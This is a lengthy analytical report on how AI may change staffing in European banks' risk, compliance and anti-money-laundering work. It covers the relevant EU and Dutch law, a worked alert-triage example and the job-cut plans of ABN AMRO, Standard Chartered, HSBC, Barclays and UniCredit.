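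Independence may still protect some jobs indirectly. Suppose the relationship manager uses a language model to write the loan proposal and the risk department uses the same model to review it. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, as Gemini did in *MortarBench*, the second check is worth much less than it seems. A supervisor could reasonably ask for a different model or a person to do the review.

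The German second-vote rule is the strongest protection for credit officers. However, a bank can use only one vote for loans it classes as low-risk under its own criteria. Deutsche Bank's "simple" loans may well be among them. If so, the rule would slow automation mainly for large and complicated loans.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A lender relying on the contract or on consent must still let applicants give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

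In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, which had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. Because the court disagreed, a bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by having an employee sign whatever the score suggests. It can pay people to judge each case properly, or it can rely on an exception and handle complaints. The second option needs far fewer employees, so the ruling may do more to remove token reviewers than to protect jobs.

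The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) sets out what a lender's staff must do when a consumer loan assessment involves automated processing. Under its rules, which have applied since 20 November 2026, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. The lender must tell rejected applicants about this right. If a bank refused 20,000 of 100,000 applications a year and 5% of the refused applicants asked for a review, the 1,000 reviews would take 750 hours at 45 minutes each, or less than half of one full-time job.

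The AI Act classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except when lenders use it to detect fraud, as the leasing association Leaseurope explains. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Parliament (2026) passed by 423 votes to 57, moved the deadline for banks to comply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. Banks will then have to assign oversight of these systems to people with the right training and authority. The act doesn't require those people to approve each loan, though it generally requires two people to verify each match made by remote biometric identification.

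How much work the act creates also depends on which models count as high-risk AI. In a March 2026 opinion, the ECB (2026) noted that banks increasingly rely on high-risk systems. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB also proposed that simple statistical methods such as logistic regression should generally not count as high-risk.

The three laws on individual borrowers do not cover the packaging manufacturer, because it is a company. They apply mainly to consumer lending, where software took over many of the decisions long ago. More people still work on each file in company lending, where banks answer mainly to banking supervisors. This leaves banks more room to cut jobs than people might expect from European AI law's reputation for strictness.

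### Does AI create more risk work than it removes?

Someone has to test every new AI system, which could create jobs in model validation. Validators check a model's data and assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened and decide whether the bank may use it. They have more to check in generative systems. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that banks should test the whole application, including the documents it searches, the software it can use and its safeguards, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

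*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well AI agents follow banking conduct rules and found that the software around a model can change its behaviour, with different effects on different models. A bank that changes how it gives an agent instructions may therefore have to test it again. Updates by the supplier could also make retesting necessary. Gibert and colleagues had Claude Sonnet grade the same presentations twice, five days apart, and the average score it gave fell by 13 points for reasons they could not identify.

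About half of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops had dedicated AI policies or committees, and some had appointed chief AI officers. None let its models keep learning after deployment, so a bank can validate each new version before using it. Singh and colleagues thought oversight by control functions and internal audit might need further development.

However, the number of new jobs is probably small. Lloyds reportedly has 800 AI models live. If each took a validator three weeks a year, the work would occupy about 55 people. Three weeks is a generous estimate for a minor tool. A large bank could lose more than 55 jobs by automating part of one credit department.

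AI agents can also take over some of the validation, such as reading a model's documentation, running tests and drafting findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) warns that banks may overestimate how much the agents contribute, because a bank that introduces them often also digitises its evidence and adds standard tests, which save time without any AI. The paper proposes comparing the agents with a workflow that has the same improvements but no language model. It reports no results yet, so how much the agents add is still unknown.

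Automated checking has also had mixed results so far. In *The Harness Is the Model*, having the agent's own model review its actions removed 33% of its rule violations. The study recommends ordinary code for rules that involve only dates or amounts. Validation also needs people with the standing to insist that a business head stop using a profitable model, whereas an agent can only write the recommendation.

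Risk departments will therefore probably employ more validators and fewer people who prepare credit files. Either way, they can account for only a small share of the job losses in the January forecast. If a third of the estimated 107,000 control staff work in risk management (a guess, since the EBA reports control functions together), a 30% productivity gain would remove about 8,000 jobs, or 4% of the 212,000. Cuts among credit analysts who work beside relationship managers would add to that, but many banks would count those analysts as front office.

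## Compliance: customer checks and money-laundering alerts

Compliance departments deal with subjects as varied as insider trading, advertising and data protection, but most of their people work on financial crime. A bank has to know who each customer is and monitor every account, so a bank with ten million customers needs roughly twice as many KYC and AML checks as one with five million, but not twice as many lawyers to interpret a new advertising rule.

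About 6,000 people work in ING's anti-money-laundering department (NL Times, 2026), roughly a tenth of the bank's staff. The estimate from the EBA's pay data, which puts control functions at about 5% of bank staff, probably leaves out many such employees because they work in operations. If Morgan Stanley counted them as compliance staff, compliance could account for more of the job losses in the January forecast than that estimate suggests.

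### The 13,000 staff at Dutch banks

The Netherlands has the best figures on this work. In October 2025 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Dutch banks expected to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as they turned to AI for routine work, according to DutchNews.nl's *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025). About 13,000 people then worked full time in the banks' anti-money-laundering departments, roughly a fifth of the sector's staff, at a cost of €1.4 billion a year.

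Dutch banks are expected to cut a fifth of their AML staff, or about 4% of all Dutch bank jobs. That is two-fifths of the 10% cut in the January forecast. The same proportional cut in AML staff would remove only 1% of bank jobs in a country where 5% of bank staff work in AML. Dutch banks have more to cut because their AML teams grew so large.

The figures of 13,000 staff and €1.4 billion come from *NextGen Poortwachters*, which the Dutch Banking Association (NVB) published in April 2024, 18 months before the newspaper used them. The cost has since risen. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), puts it at about €1.6 billion in 2024 for eight banks, with staff still at about 13,000. The NVB's *Inzicht in banken* (2025) gives €1.7 billion for the same year. Its staffing figure contains a misprint but seems to be a little over 12,000.

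Dutch banks hired most of these people after prosecutors and supervisors found serious failings. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a criminal case over its money-laundering controls, and ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and supervisor, also intervened at six of the eight banks that the Algemene Rekenkamer examined. Banks then reported more unusual transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which passes suspicious cases to the police. Reports rose from almost 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024.

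The banks spend €1.6 billion a year, or about €3,000 per report, although much of that pays for checks on customers they never report. The FIU had 64 staff to deal with the reports, or one for about every 8,000. If AI only helped banks write more reports, the FIU could do little with the extra ones.

Executives from ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank and ASN Bank gave another reason for cutting jobs, DutchNews.nl reports. They said banks had cleared their backlogs, so the hiring drive was over. If so, some of the 2,600 jobs would disappear even without AI. But the Algemene Rekenkamer found that by 2024 the banks' costs were shifting from repairing old failings to regular work. Both accounts could be right if banks moved the people who had cleared the backlogs into regular checks. Cutting those jobs now would require banks to do the regular work faster or do less of it.

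### A customer review

Suppose the packaging manufacturer from the loan example appoints a new finance director, Maria Silva, two years after it borrowed the €2 million. The bank then has to update its KYC file on the company. The table shows which kind of tool suits each step.

| Step | Tool | What it does | What remains for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the review | Fixed rules | Spots the new director in the company register and opens a case | Nothing |
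| Gather the data | Fixed rules | Downloads the register entry and the latest accounts | Finding documents that no register holds |
| Screen the name | Fixed rules and a scoring model | Compares it with lists of sanctioned people and politicians, and ranks the matches | Resolving the likely matches |
| Search the news | Generative AI | Reads articles in several languages and sets aside those about other people | Reading the articles that remain |
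| Question the customer | Generative AI | Drafts an email about anything unclear | Judging whether the answer is believable |
| Rate the risk | Scoring model | Proposes low, medium or high | Confirming or changing the rating |
| Write up the file | Generative AI | Drafts a summary with references to the documents | Checking and approving it |

The news search has probably changed most. Older software looks for words such as "fraud" near the name Maria Silva and may return 40 articles, nearly all about other people with the same name. A language model can compare the age, employer and home town in each article with the KYC file. But it could reject the one article about the right Maria Silva because the journalist got her age wrong. A careful bank would have the model give a reason for each rejection and treat missing details as unresolved.

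Banks can also save labour by doing fewer reviews. Many review every customer at fixed intervals. The NVB wants banks to move towards reviews that start when something changes, as its *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* explains. Suppose a bank has 90,000 business customers and reviews each one every three years, or 30,000 a year. If only 10% of customers change in a way that matters each year, the bank would need 9,000 reviews, 70% fewer. Fixed rules could detect most of the changes.

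### A transaction alert

Now suppose the manufacturer sells surplus boxes to the public for a weekend and deposits €12,000 in cash. The bank's monitoring software flags the deposit because a programmer set it to raise an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000, a simple rule the NVB uses as an example. Rules like this are easy to explain, but they produce many false positives because each one covers only one kind of behaviour.

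A scoring model can then estimate how likely the alert is to lead to a report. The bank trains the model on old alerts with known outcomes, using facts such as how much cash the customer deposited in recent months and how stable the customer's past behaviour was. If the score falls below a threshold, the software closes the alert and no analyst sees it. The manufacturer has banked there for years and seldom handles cash, so its score could be above or below the threshold.

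If the alert stays open, generative AI can collect the firm's transactions, its KYC file and any earlier alerts, and draft a question for the firm about the cash. The analyst reads the answer, perhaps with copies of the till receipts, and decides whether it makes sense. If it doesn't, the AI drafts a report to the FIU. The NVB says that analysts at Dutch banks, not automated systems, currently decide whether to report.

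Dutch banks do this monitoring after the payment has gone through, so the customer usually isn't waiting for the result. Nearly all the time that better software saves in alert reviews is staff time, whereas in payment investigations it is mostly waiting time. A claim of "50% faster" is therefore much stronger evidence about jobs when it refers to alert reviews.

A bank can also replace the rules with a scoring model that rates every customer directly. The model could flag a customer who makes five deposits of €9,000 and then transfers the money abroad, a pattern that a rule with a €10,000 limit would miss. Such a model can find more laundering, but it gives the bank less control over which risks are covered, because one model has to detect many kinds of behaviour.

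Both kinds of scoring model are usually trained on analysts' past decisions, and banks seldom find out whether the money was criminal. The NVB accepts that there is no gold standard for these training data. If analysts were too suspicious of some groups, the model will repeat the bias. In the Netherlands, the Algemene Rekenkamer found signs of discrimination and reported that mosques and migrant churches suffered far more from checks than Catholic and Protestant churches. Banks can test a model for bias by comparing its false positive rates between groups. Generative AI needs the same test, since *MortarBench* also found bias based on names in the language models it tested.

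Better drafting could improve the reports. The Algemene Rekenkamer scored 647 reports from five larger banks on a scale from 1 to 6, checking for instance whether each explained who was involved and why the bank had investigated. The average ranged from 4.9 at the best bank to 2.7 at the worst. At one large bank, quality fell considerably in weeks when it filed many reports, mainly because staff used standard texts without explaining the case. A language model can write a specific explanation for each report in seconds, but it may also make a weak case look stronger than it is, and the analyst has to be able to recognise when that happens.

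### Ten thousand alerts

To see how much work a scoring model can save and what it may miss, suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are real, meaning that a careful analyst would report them. This mix is realistic, since banks commonly estimate that 90% to 95% of their alerts are false positives. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, the bank needs about 3,333 hours a month, the work of roughly 24 people.

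The bank now introduces a model that closes 60% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 1% of the real ones.

| | Before | Closed by the model | Left for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 9,500 | 5,700 | 3,800 |
| Real alerts | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| All alerts | 10,000 | 5,705 | 4,295 |
| Hours at 20 minutes each | 3,333 | 1,902 | 1,432 |

The model cuts the work by 57%, so ten people can do what 24 did, but the bank misses five cases it might otherwise have caught.

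Missing five out of 500 real alerts seems acceptable to the bank, since analysts miss cases too. If they wrongly close 5% of the real alerts, the bank was already missing 25 a month. With the model it would miss about 30, unless it used some of the saved time to review the remaining alerts more carefully. If that cut the analysts' error rate to 3%, the total would fall to about 20, and the bank would catch more cases than before with fewer people. The NVB makes a similar argument. It calls a standard of "no SAR left behind" unrealistic (a SAR is a suspicious activity report) and wants banks to show a net improvement instead. One target it gives as an example is catching 95% of the cases worth investigating, which would allow 25 misses here.

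A supervisor has good reasons to give the five cases more weight. One could involve terrorist financing or a large drug network, but in a simple count it matters no more than the case of a shopkeeper who can't explain €11,000. The harm also falls mostly on people outside the bank, while the bank keeps the saving. If all five cases use the same method, criminals who discover the gap can exploit it repeatedly, whereas 24 analysts' mistakes are likely to be more scattered.

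A bank might see five errors among 10,000 alerts, while a supervisor's inspector may start from one customer whom the police have arrested and find that software closed the alert without anyone reading it. In hindsight, that looks much worse than an analyst's honest mistake, even if analysts miss more cases overall.

Fines make banks careful for the same reason. In July 2026 DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for "structural shortcomings" in monitoring some of its high-risk customers, according to NL Times' *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million for inadequate money laundering checks* (2026). If staff cost €60 an hour, the model in the example saves the bank about €1.4 million a year, so one such fine would cancel about six years of savings. But DNB fined the bank for a weakness that persisted in its files for about a year, and the published reason doesn't mention a model. A bank is in a better position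 if it measures how many cases its software misses and can explain why it accepts that number.

This is hard to measure. Banks usually have analysts review a sample of the alerts the software closed. If a bank checks 10% of them, or about 570, it will find an average of 0.5 real cases. It has about a 59% chance of finding none, which might lead managers to think the model never makes mistakes. Reviewing the sample would also take 190 hours, lowering the saving from 57% to 51%. The NVB warns that samples are often small and that analysts may review them less thoroughly than normal alerts, so even finding no real cases leaves considerable doubt about whether the software missed any.

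False alerts also do harm, because each one can lead to questions about an innocent customer's finances, and some customers lose their accounts. The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that DNB has acknowledged that its own strict approach may have contributed to excessive checks. The supervisor therefore has a reason to welcome the 5,700 closures as well as to worry about the five.

### What banks and researchers have found

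HSBC has published the most striking results from a European bank. In 2023 it said that a scoring system developed with Google had cut its alerts by about 60% while finding two to four times as much suspicious activity. Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch was at the centre of one of Europe's largest money-laundering scandals, had earlier used machine learning to detect fraud. According to a case study by Teradata, its software supplier, this cut false positives by 60% and caught 50% more real fraud. Fraud is easier than money laundering for a model to learn to detect, because victims complain and the bank finds out which payments were fraudulent.

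HSBC may have saved less work than its result suggests. It is more realistic than in the example above to assume that a false alert takes 20 minutes and a real one four hours, because the analyst has to investigate a real alert fully and write a report. The 10,000 alerts then take about 5,170 hours. If the bank reduces them to 4,000 but finds twice as many real cases, it has 3,000 false alerts and 1,000 real ones, which take 5,000 hours, so it needs almost as many people as before. Even the model in the invented example, which finds no extra cases, would save only 37% of the hours under these assumptions.

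This may partly explain why better software hasn't yet made AML work cheaper. Dutch banks' costs rose by 16.7% after inflation between 2021 and 2024, when the industry was already using scoring models of this kind. Banks were trying to satisfy supervisors in those years, so they had more reason to find cases than to save money. Now that the hiring drive is over, they may choose to save money instead.

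ABN AMRO has the most ambitious published target. It wants to replace 35% of the staff in its anti-money-laundering division with AI, according to DutchNews.nl's *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, many in anti-money laundering* (2026). DutchNews.nl's *ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs in latest banking sector shake-up* reports the bank's overall cuts. Jaap van der Molen, ABN AMRO's head of financial crime, told a conference that "on paper you could build an entire case file with AI." He expects software to scan transactions alongside company records, and analysts only to verify the results.

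As Van der Molen describes it, an analyst would still look at every file. A 35% cut is possible if verifying a file takes about a third less time than preparing and judging it does now. That seems achievable for ordinary files, since analysts spend much of their time gathering information. But 35% is a target, and ABN AMRO would have to show that the checks stay good enough while staff leave. ABN AMRO says it took further measures to strengthen its AML processes after the shortcomings that led to its fine.

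ING also expects technology to automate repetitive KYC checks and let output grow without an equivalent increase in staff, Eurofound reports. That is a more modest claim than replacing a third of the department. Only some of ING's 1,250 planned job cuts will fall on AML work. If all of them did, they would remove about 21% of the 6,000 people there, close to the 20% that Dutch banks expected as a group.

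Unlike scoring models, language models can invent facts. To address this, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a system that first collects the evidence for an alert, including the bank's guidance, the customer's background and connected transactions. The model must then cite that evidence for each point and list separately what supports the suspicion, what contradicts it and what is missing.

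The system also tests whether the model's explanation matches its recommendation by making a small, plausible change to the case and checking that the recommendation changes sensibly. For the packaging manufacturer, it might replace the €12,000 in cash with a bank transfer from a regular customer. If the explanation cited the cash but the model still recommends an investigation after the change, the explanation was probably wrong. The test is useful, but a model can pass it and still be mistaken. For example, it could treat every large cash deposit as suspicious and give consistent reasons.

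Torres and colleagues conclude that such systems can give decision-makers practical support, which falls short of replacing them. Checking citations also takes time. Luo and colleagues found with investment memos that even a low error rate per claim can leave many documents with a mistake. An AML report with such a mistake could implicate an innocent person in a crime.

### Regulatory reports and new rules

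A smaller group prepares the figures that banks send to supervisors, such as how much capital the bank holds. Software already fills in most of the templates, and staff mainly investigate why a number has changed or why two reports don't match, which is similar to reconciliation work in the middle office. Generative AI can draft the explanation, but ordinary code is better at producing the right number. Many of these employees work in finance departments, so it's unclear whether the January forecast includes them.

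Generative AI is well suited to tracking new rules. For example, under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, a person who owns exactly 25% of a company will count as a beneficial owner, whereas today the stake must generally exceed 25%. A model can search thousands of pages of internal procedures for the old threshold and suggest new wording, which might otherwise take a team weeks. A lawyer still has to decide what the change means for a complicated company. Far fewer people do this work than the thousands who review customers and alerts, so even a large productivity gain would remove few jobs.

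### What the law lets software decide

A Dutch ruling in October 2022 gave banks more freedom to use software in customer checks. Bunq, an online bank, used data to work out why customers wanted an account and how they were likely to behave, instead of asking each customer in the traditional way. DNB, the Dutch central bank, ordered it to change its methods. The Dutch appeals tribunal for business cases mostly sided with bunq, although DNB won on some points. The law sets the result a bank must achieve but lets the bank choose the method, so DNB would have had to show that bunq's approach failed to achieve that result.

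The ruling lets a bank choose software over questionnaires, but the bank is still responsible for the results and needs enough people to act on what the software finds. In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for not properly following up on signs of possible money laundering.

The EU regulation will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Article 76 explicitly allows banks to make automated decisions, including with AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" for some of them. The table gives an interpretation of the article.

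| Decision | Does Article 76 require a person? | Probable effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert as a false positive | Not listed | Software can close many alerts alone |
| Report a suspicion to the FIU | Not listed | Analysts will probably keep deciding, at least at first |
| Accept, refuse or drop a customer | Yes | Someone has to judge the case |
| Increase or reduce the checks on a customer | Yes | Someone has to judge the case |

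If this reading is right, the regulation protects KYC jobs better than jobs in alert review. It may still cover some alert review, because closing alerts on the same customer month after month could amount to reducing the checks on that customer. The NVB reads the requirement more broadly, to include blocking a transaction. The NVB also expects banks to need strict quality checks if software ever files reports by itself.

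The rule on accepting customers could create work. Some banks now open ordinary accounts automatically within minutes. If an employee had to spend two minutes on each of a million new accounts a year, the bank would need about 20 more people. It would need far fewer if supervisors allowed employees to check only doubtful applications. But approving hundreds of files a day without opening them is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention.

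Customers will also be able to ask for an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except where the decision concerns a report to the FIU. Banks don't have to reveal everything about their models, since criminals could use the details to avoid detection. The NVB cites a 2024 Dutch court ruling, again involving bunq, which confirmed that AML duties can outweigh a person's request for a detailed explanation of a model.

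The AI Act adds little here because it does not class AML systems as high-risk. Much will depend on the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new EU body that writes the detailed standards and guidelines under the regulation and will directly supervise selected institutions from 2028. If AMLA lets banks meet the requirement by having people check exceptions and samples, they could run KYC with far fewer analysts than if AMLA expects someone to study every file.

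### Will new duties absorb the time saved?

The regulation will require banks to collect more information, including customers' place of birth, nationality and occupation, as NVB's *Inbreng Commissiedebat Bestrijding Witwassen en Terrorismefinanciering* explains. It will also widen the group of politicians, officials and relatives who need extra checks. From July 2027, all four shareholders in an equally owned company will count as owners, whereas none of them does today on the basis of shareholdings alone. Banks will have to update every customer's information at least every five years, and every year for high-risk customers, which limits their ability to review customers only when their circumstances change.

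Software can do most of this work. Suppose a bank has eight million customers and asks them for the missing details in its app. If 5% don't answer and an employee spends 15 minutes on each of them, the follow-up takes 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 59 people. That is 2% of the staff in an AML department of 3,000. The bank would need fewer people if the Dutch parliament gave it one-off access to the population register, as the NVB has requested. The NVB also wants banks to be allowed to wait until a customer's next regular review before completing the file, which would spread the work over several years.

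Extra checks on high-risk customers take more work, because an analyst may need hours to establish where a politician's money came from. If the wider definition gave the same bank 10,000 more such customers and each took four hours a year, it would need about 24 more people. Unlike filling in the missing birthplaces, this work would have to be repeated every year.

Other changes will reduce the workload. Dutch banks now report "unusual" transactions, a lower standard than the "suspicious" one used in most EU countries. They will switch to the "suspicious" standard in 2027, so they should file fewer reports. However, they may have to investigate each case more thoroughly, because the Netherlands chose the lower standard partly to spare banks that work. The NVB is also discussing with DNB which checks banks could stop because they hardly hinder criminals.

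The Dutch government supports lighter checks where the risk is low. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, ministers said their new approach aimed to reduce burdens on honest customers and raise barriers for criminals. The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, told two members of parliament in written answers that he couldn't estimate what banks spend on AML staff, but he expected that matching checks to risk could lower their costs (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). If a bank stops asking low-risk customers unnecessary questions, it may cut analysts and credit AI for a saving that came mostly from the change in policy.

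The new duties will probably delay job cuts more than prevent them. Dutch banks expected to cut the 2,600 jobs over two years, and the regulation takes effect in July 2027, three months before that period ends. Few managers will want to lose experienced analysts while rewriting their procedures, so some of those cuts may well be delayed until 2028 or later.

A strict new supervisor could take up far more staff time than the extra data. At most of the Dutch banks that DNB ordered to repair their controls, the work ran three to four years past the original deadline, and the banks kept large teams throughout. If AMLA finds serious failings after it starts direct supervision in 2028, the banks concerned may have to hire analysts again, however good their software is by then.

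## What banks' own staffing plans show

Several large European banks have announced job cuts since 2024, and a few have named the departments that will shrink. Their plans show whether the cuts fall in the areas named in the January forecast and, less clearly, whether AI is the reason. The totals are hard to compare because banks can shrink a department in several ways, each with a different effect on headcount.

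### From spare time to fewer jobs

If new software saves a payments department the work of 100 people, the bank has four main ways to make the department smaller.

| Route | What happens | Effect on the bank's employee headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | 100 people retire or resign and the bank doesn't replace them | Falls by 100, usually over several years |
| Redundancy | The bank dismisses 100 people or pays them to leave | Falls by 100 quickly, but the bank pays severance first |
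| Redeployment | 100 people move to other jobs in the bank | Stays the same if the jobs are new, and falls by 100 if they fill vacancies |
| Cuts to contractors | The bank ends the contracts of 100 external workers | Stays the same, unless the bank counts contractors |

Redeployment can reduce headcount without layoffs because a clerk who moves into a vacant branch job fills a post that would otherwise have gone to an outside applicant.

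Headcount can also fall without any reduction in work, as when a bank sells a subsidiary and the employees usually go to the buyer. Some targets are "net", meaning the bank subtracts new hires from departures, so more people leave than the target suggests.

### ABN AMRO

In November 2025 ABN AMRO announced a net cut of 5,200 full-time-equivalent jobs between 2024 and 2028. More than 1,000 had already gone. The bank expected about half of the total cut to come from attrition, or about 2,600 jobs over four years, which is about 3% of the workforce a year.

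ABN AMRO plans to cut 5,200 jobs by 2028. It had 22,000 full-time staff and 3,670 contractors at the end of 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch bank ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs by 2028*. The cut is 24% of employees, or 20% of employees and contractors together, so reports that call it nearly a quarter of the workforce and those that call it a fifth are both right. If contractors count towards the target, the bank could reach much of it by letting contracts end, and far fewer than 5,200 employees would have to go.

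ABN AMRO's chief executive, Marguerite Bérard, said that AI could help shrink customer service, operations and anti-money-laundering work by up to 35%. A 35% cut in those three areas would account for all 5,200 job losses only if they employed almost 15,000 people, or two-thirds of the bank's employees. They probably employ fewer, so a good part of the reduction must come from elsewhere. Customer service is also front-office work, so the departments where ABN AMRO expects most from AI only partly match those in Morgan Stanley's forecast.

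The bank's press release mainly attributes the cuts to a simpler organisation. It also mentions fewer legal entities, the retirement of old systems, and AI, and sets a target cost-to-income ratio below 55%. Bérard put more weight on AI, saying it is "increasingly capable of performing tasks currently handled by staff".

EMARKETER's *Will AI cost Europe’s banking sector 200,000 jobs?* lists the plan among reductions unrelated to AI and links it to ABN AMRO's purchase of two other banks, Hauck Aufhäuser Lampe and NIBC. "Unrelated" is too strong, given what Bérard said, but mergers do create duplicate departments. ABN AMRO is also selling its personal-loan business, Alfam, to Rabobank, and any employees who move with Alfam will leave ABN AMRO's headcount but keep their jobs.

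Dutch unions were angry, partly because the bank had made a profit of €2.5 billion the year before. Harma Pethke of De Unie described a "shockwave" through the organisation. Arne Gorter of FNV warned of more strain on a workforce that already had record sick leave. Attrition carries that risk because people retire whether or not software can do their work yet.

### Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered's plan fits the forecast best, although the London-based bank focuses on Asia and does most of its business outside Europe. In May 2026 it said it would cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030 (Standard Chartered, 2026). It had about 51,000 people in support services in June 2025, out of 80,000 worldwide, according to *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030* (Li, 2026). A 15% cut is therefore about 7,650 jobs, or 9.6% of the whole bank, almost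 exactly the percentage in the January forecast.

The label covers more than central services, though. In Standard Chartered's *Investor Event transcript* (2026), Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, defined corporate functions as "technology, operations, all of our support areas". She later called the target a cut in "back-office headcount". A reader who saw only "back-office headcount" would probably not expect it to include software engineers.

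Few of these jobs are likely to be in Europe, but they would count as "European banking jobs" if Morgan Stanley's total includes Standard Chartered's worldwide staff. The bank has 43% of its staff, about 34,000 people, in shared service centres, and Kapilashrami said that having so many people and processes in one place makes it easier to standardise the work and use AI.

Standard Chartered's other targets suggest that its total headcount may hardly fall by 2028. The bank wants income to grow by 5% to 7% a year from 2025 to 2028 and income per employee to rise by 20%, according to Human Resources Online's *Standard Chartered plans 15% cut to corporate functions roles*. Three years of such growth would raise income by 16% to 23%. If both targets start from 2025, headcount in 2028 would be between 3.5% lower and 2% higher than in 2025. This range is a calculation from the targets, not a forecast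 by the bank. A spokesperson said that growth in client-facing work would offset some of the cuts.

Standard Chartered also shows how productivity can rise without job cuts. Noelle Eder, its head of technology and operations, said that each full-time-equivalent employee in operations now gets through 30% more work than a couple of years ago, the same percentage Morgan Stanley used in its May note. She attributed the gain to new core systems and continuous improvement, then turned to what AI would add. Kapilashrami described the goal as separating business growth from headcount growth.

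About 3% of the bank's staff leave each year through natural attrition, according to the Miami Herald. If that rate applies to corporate functions and the bank replaces nobody, those functions would shrink by about 13% in four and a half years, which is most of the target. But it will have to replace some of the people who leave. The bank also relies on redeployment. Employees who had retrained or changed roles filled more than half of its new jobs last year, up from less than 30% about 18 months ago. But the spokesperson said that not everyone would be reskilled, so some redundancies seem likely.

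### HSBC

Some reports have presented HSBC's possible 20,000 job cuts as a plan. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the bank was considering cuts of about that size, and Reuters noted that it had made no final decisions, according to Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026). In its account of Morgan Stanley's May note, eFinancialCareers wrote that HSBC had "committed" to cutting 20,000 jobs using AI. But in October, Human Resources Director called HSBC's case less settled than the others.

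Cutting 20,000 jobs would remove about 9.5% of HSBC's more than 210,000 full-time employees. Morgan Stanley estimated that 20% of HSBC's central-services jobs could go. If both figures describe the same cut, HSBC has about 100,000 people in central services, nearly half its workforce. The figures are compatible but may be unrelated.

The cuts that Bloomberg reported in October 2026 fit the forecast much less well. Cameron describes HSBC's plan to cut about half of the management and specialist jobs in its UK wealth division and 70% of the division's financial advisers. Advisers bring in revenue, so by the forecast's reasoning they should be among the last people a bank replaces. Bloomberg's sources said HSBC wants to use AI to serve affluent customers more efficiently.

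One division of one bank can't disprove the forecast, and the number of advisers may be small. But HSBC apparently thinks it can keep these customers with far fewer people. If it succeeds, other banks will have less reason to protect front-office jobs.

### Barclays

Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 of its 93,000 jobs by the end of the year, including 1,000 that had already gone. Anna Cross, its finance director, said around 60% of the "actions" related to support functions.

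Human Resources Director reports that the 60% applies only to cuts in the second half of the year. That is 60% of about 4,000 jobs, or 2,400 support jobs rather than 3,000. The word "actions" could also refer to the cost of the restructuring rather than the number of people. The share in back office, middle office, risk and compliance is lower still, because the support jobs include developers, whom the forecast doesn't mention.

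The other 40% or so presumably includes many customer-facing jobs. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Cross said better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year. Barclays also has about 10% fewer employees per branch.

The cuts focus on the UK retail bank, but the BBC reported that a significant share would be in India, where staff do some of its back-office work. British employment figures will therefore exclude some of the back-office cuts.

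Barclays expects its efficiency programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027. Spread over 5,000 job cuts, that would be £220,000 per job, far more than a typical support employee costs. At a more plausible £80,000 each, the cuts would save £400 million, a little over a third of the total, and less if many of the jobs are in India. Most of the savings must therefore come from something else, such as suppliers, buildings, old systems or jobs cut earlier in the programme.

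### UniCredit

UniCredit has the most dramatic target. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that the Italian bank has 50% of its staff in the back office and wants to reduce this to 25%, according to eFinancialCareers. Because this is a journalist's account of an analyst's summary, the exact wording of UniCredit's aim and its definition of back office remain uncertain.

Halving the back office's share of staff is not the same as halving the back office. For a bank with 100 employees, 50 of them in the back office, these are some of the ways to get to 25%:

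| Change in total staff | Back office | Front office |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 to 25 | 50 to 75 |
| 10% fewer | 50 to 22.5 | 50 to 67.5 |
| 20% fewer | 50 to 20 | 50 to 60 |
| 33% fewer | 50 to 16.7 | 50 to 50 |

If UniCredit kept its front office the same size, it would have to cut two-thirds of its back-office jobs and a third of all its jobs. That is far more than the 20% at the top of Morgan Stanley's May range, so UniCredit must be planning to move or hire many people into the front office, unless it changes how it classifies jobs.

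UniCredit has already done something similar in Italy. Central functions' share of staff there has fallen from 52% to 30%, while the branch network's has risen from 48% to 70%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Casadei writes in *UniCredit hires 500 young people* that support structures and the holding company shrank by 20% while a similar proportion of workers strengthened the branches. A 20% cut would have lowered the central share only to about 42%, so the figure probably means 20 percentage points. In that case, about a fifth of the Italian staff moved from central functions to branches, or left and were replaced by people in branches.

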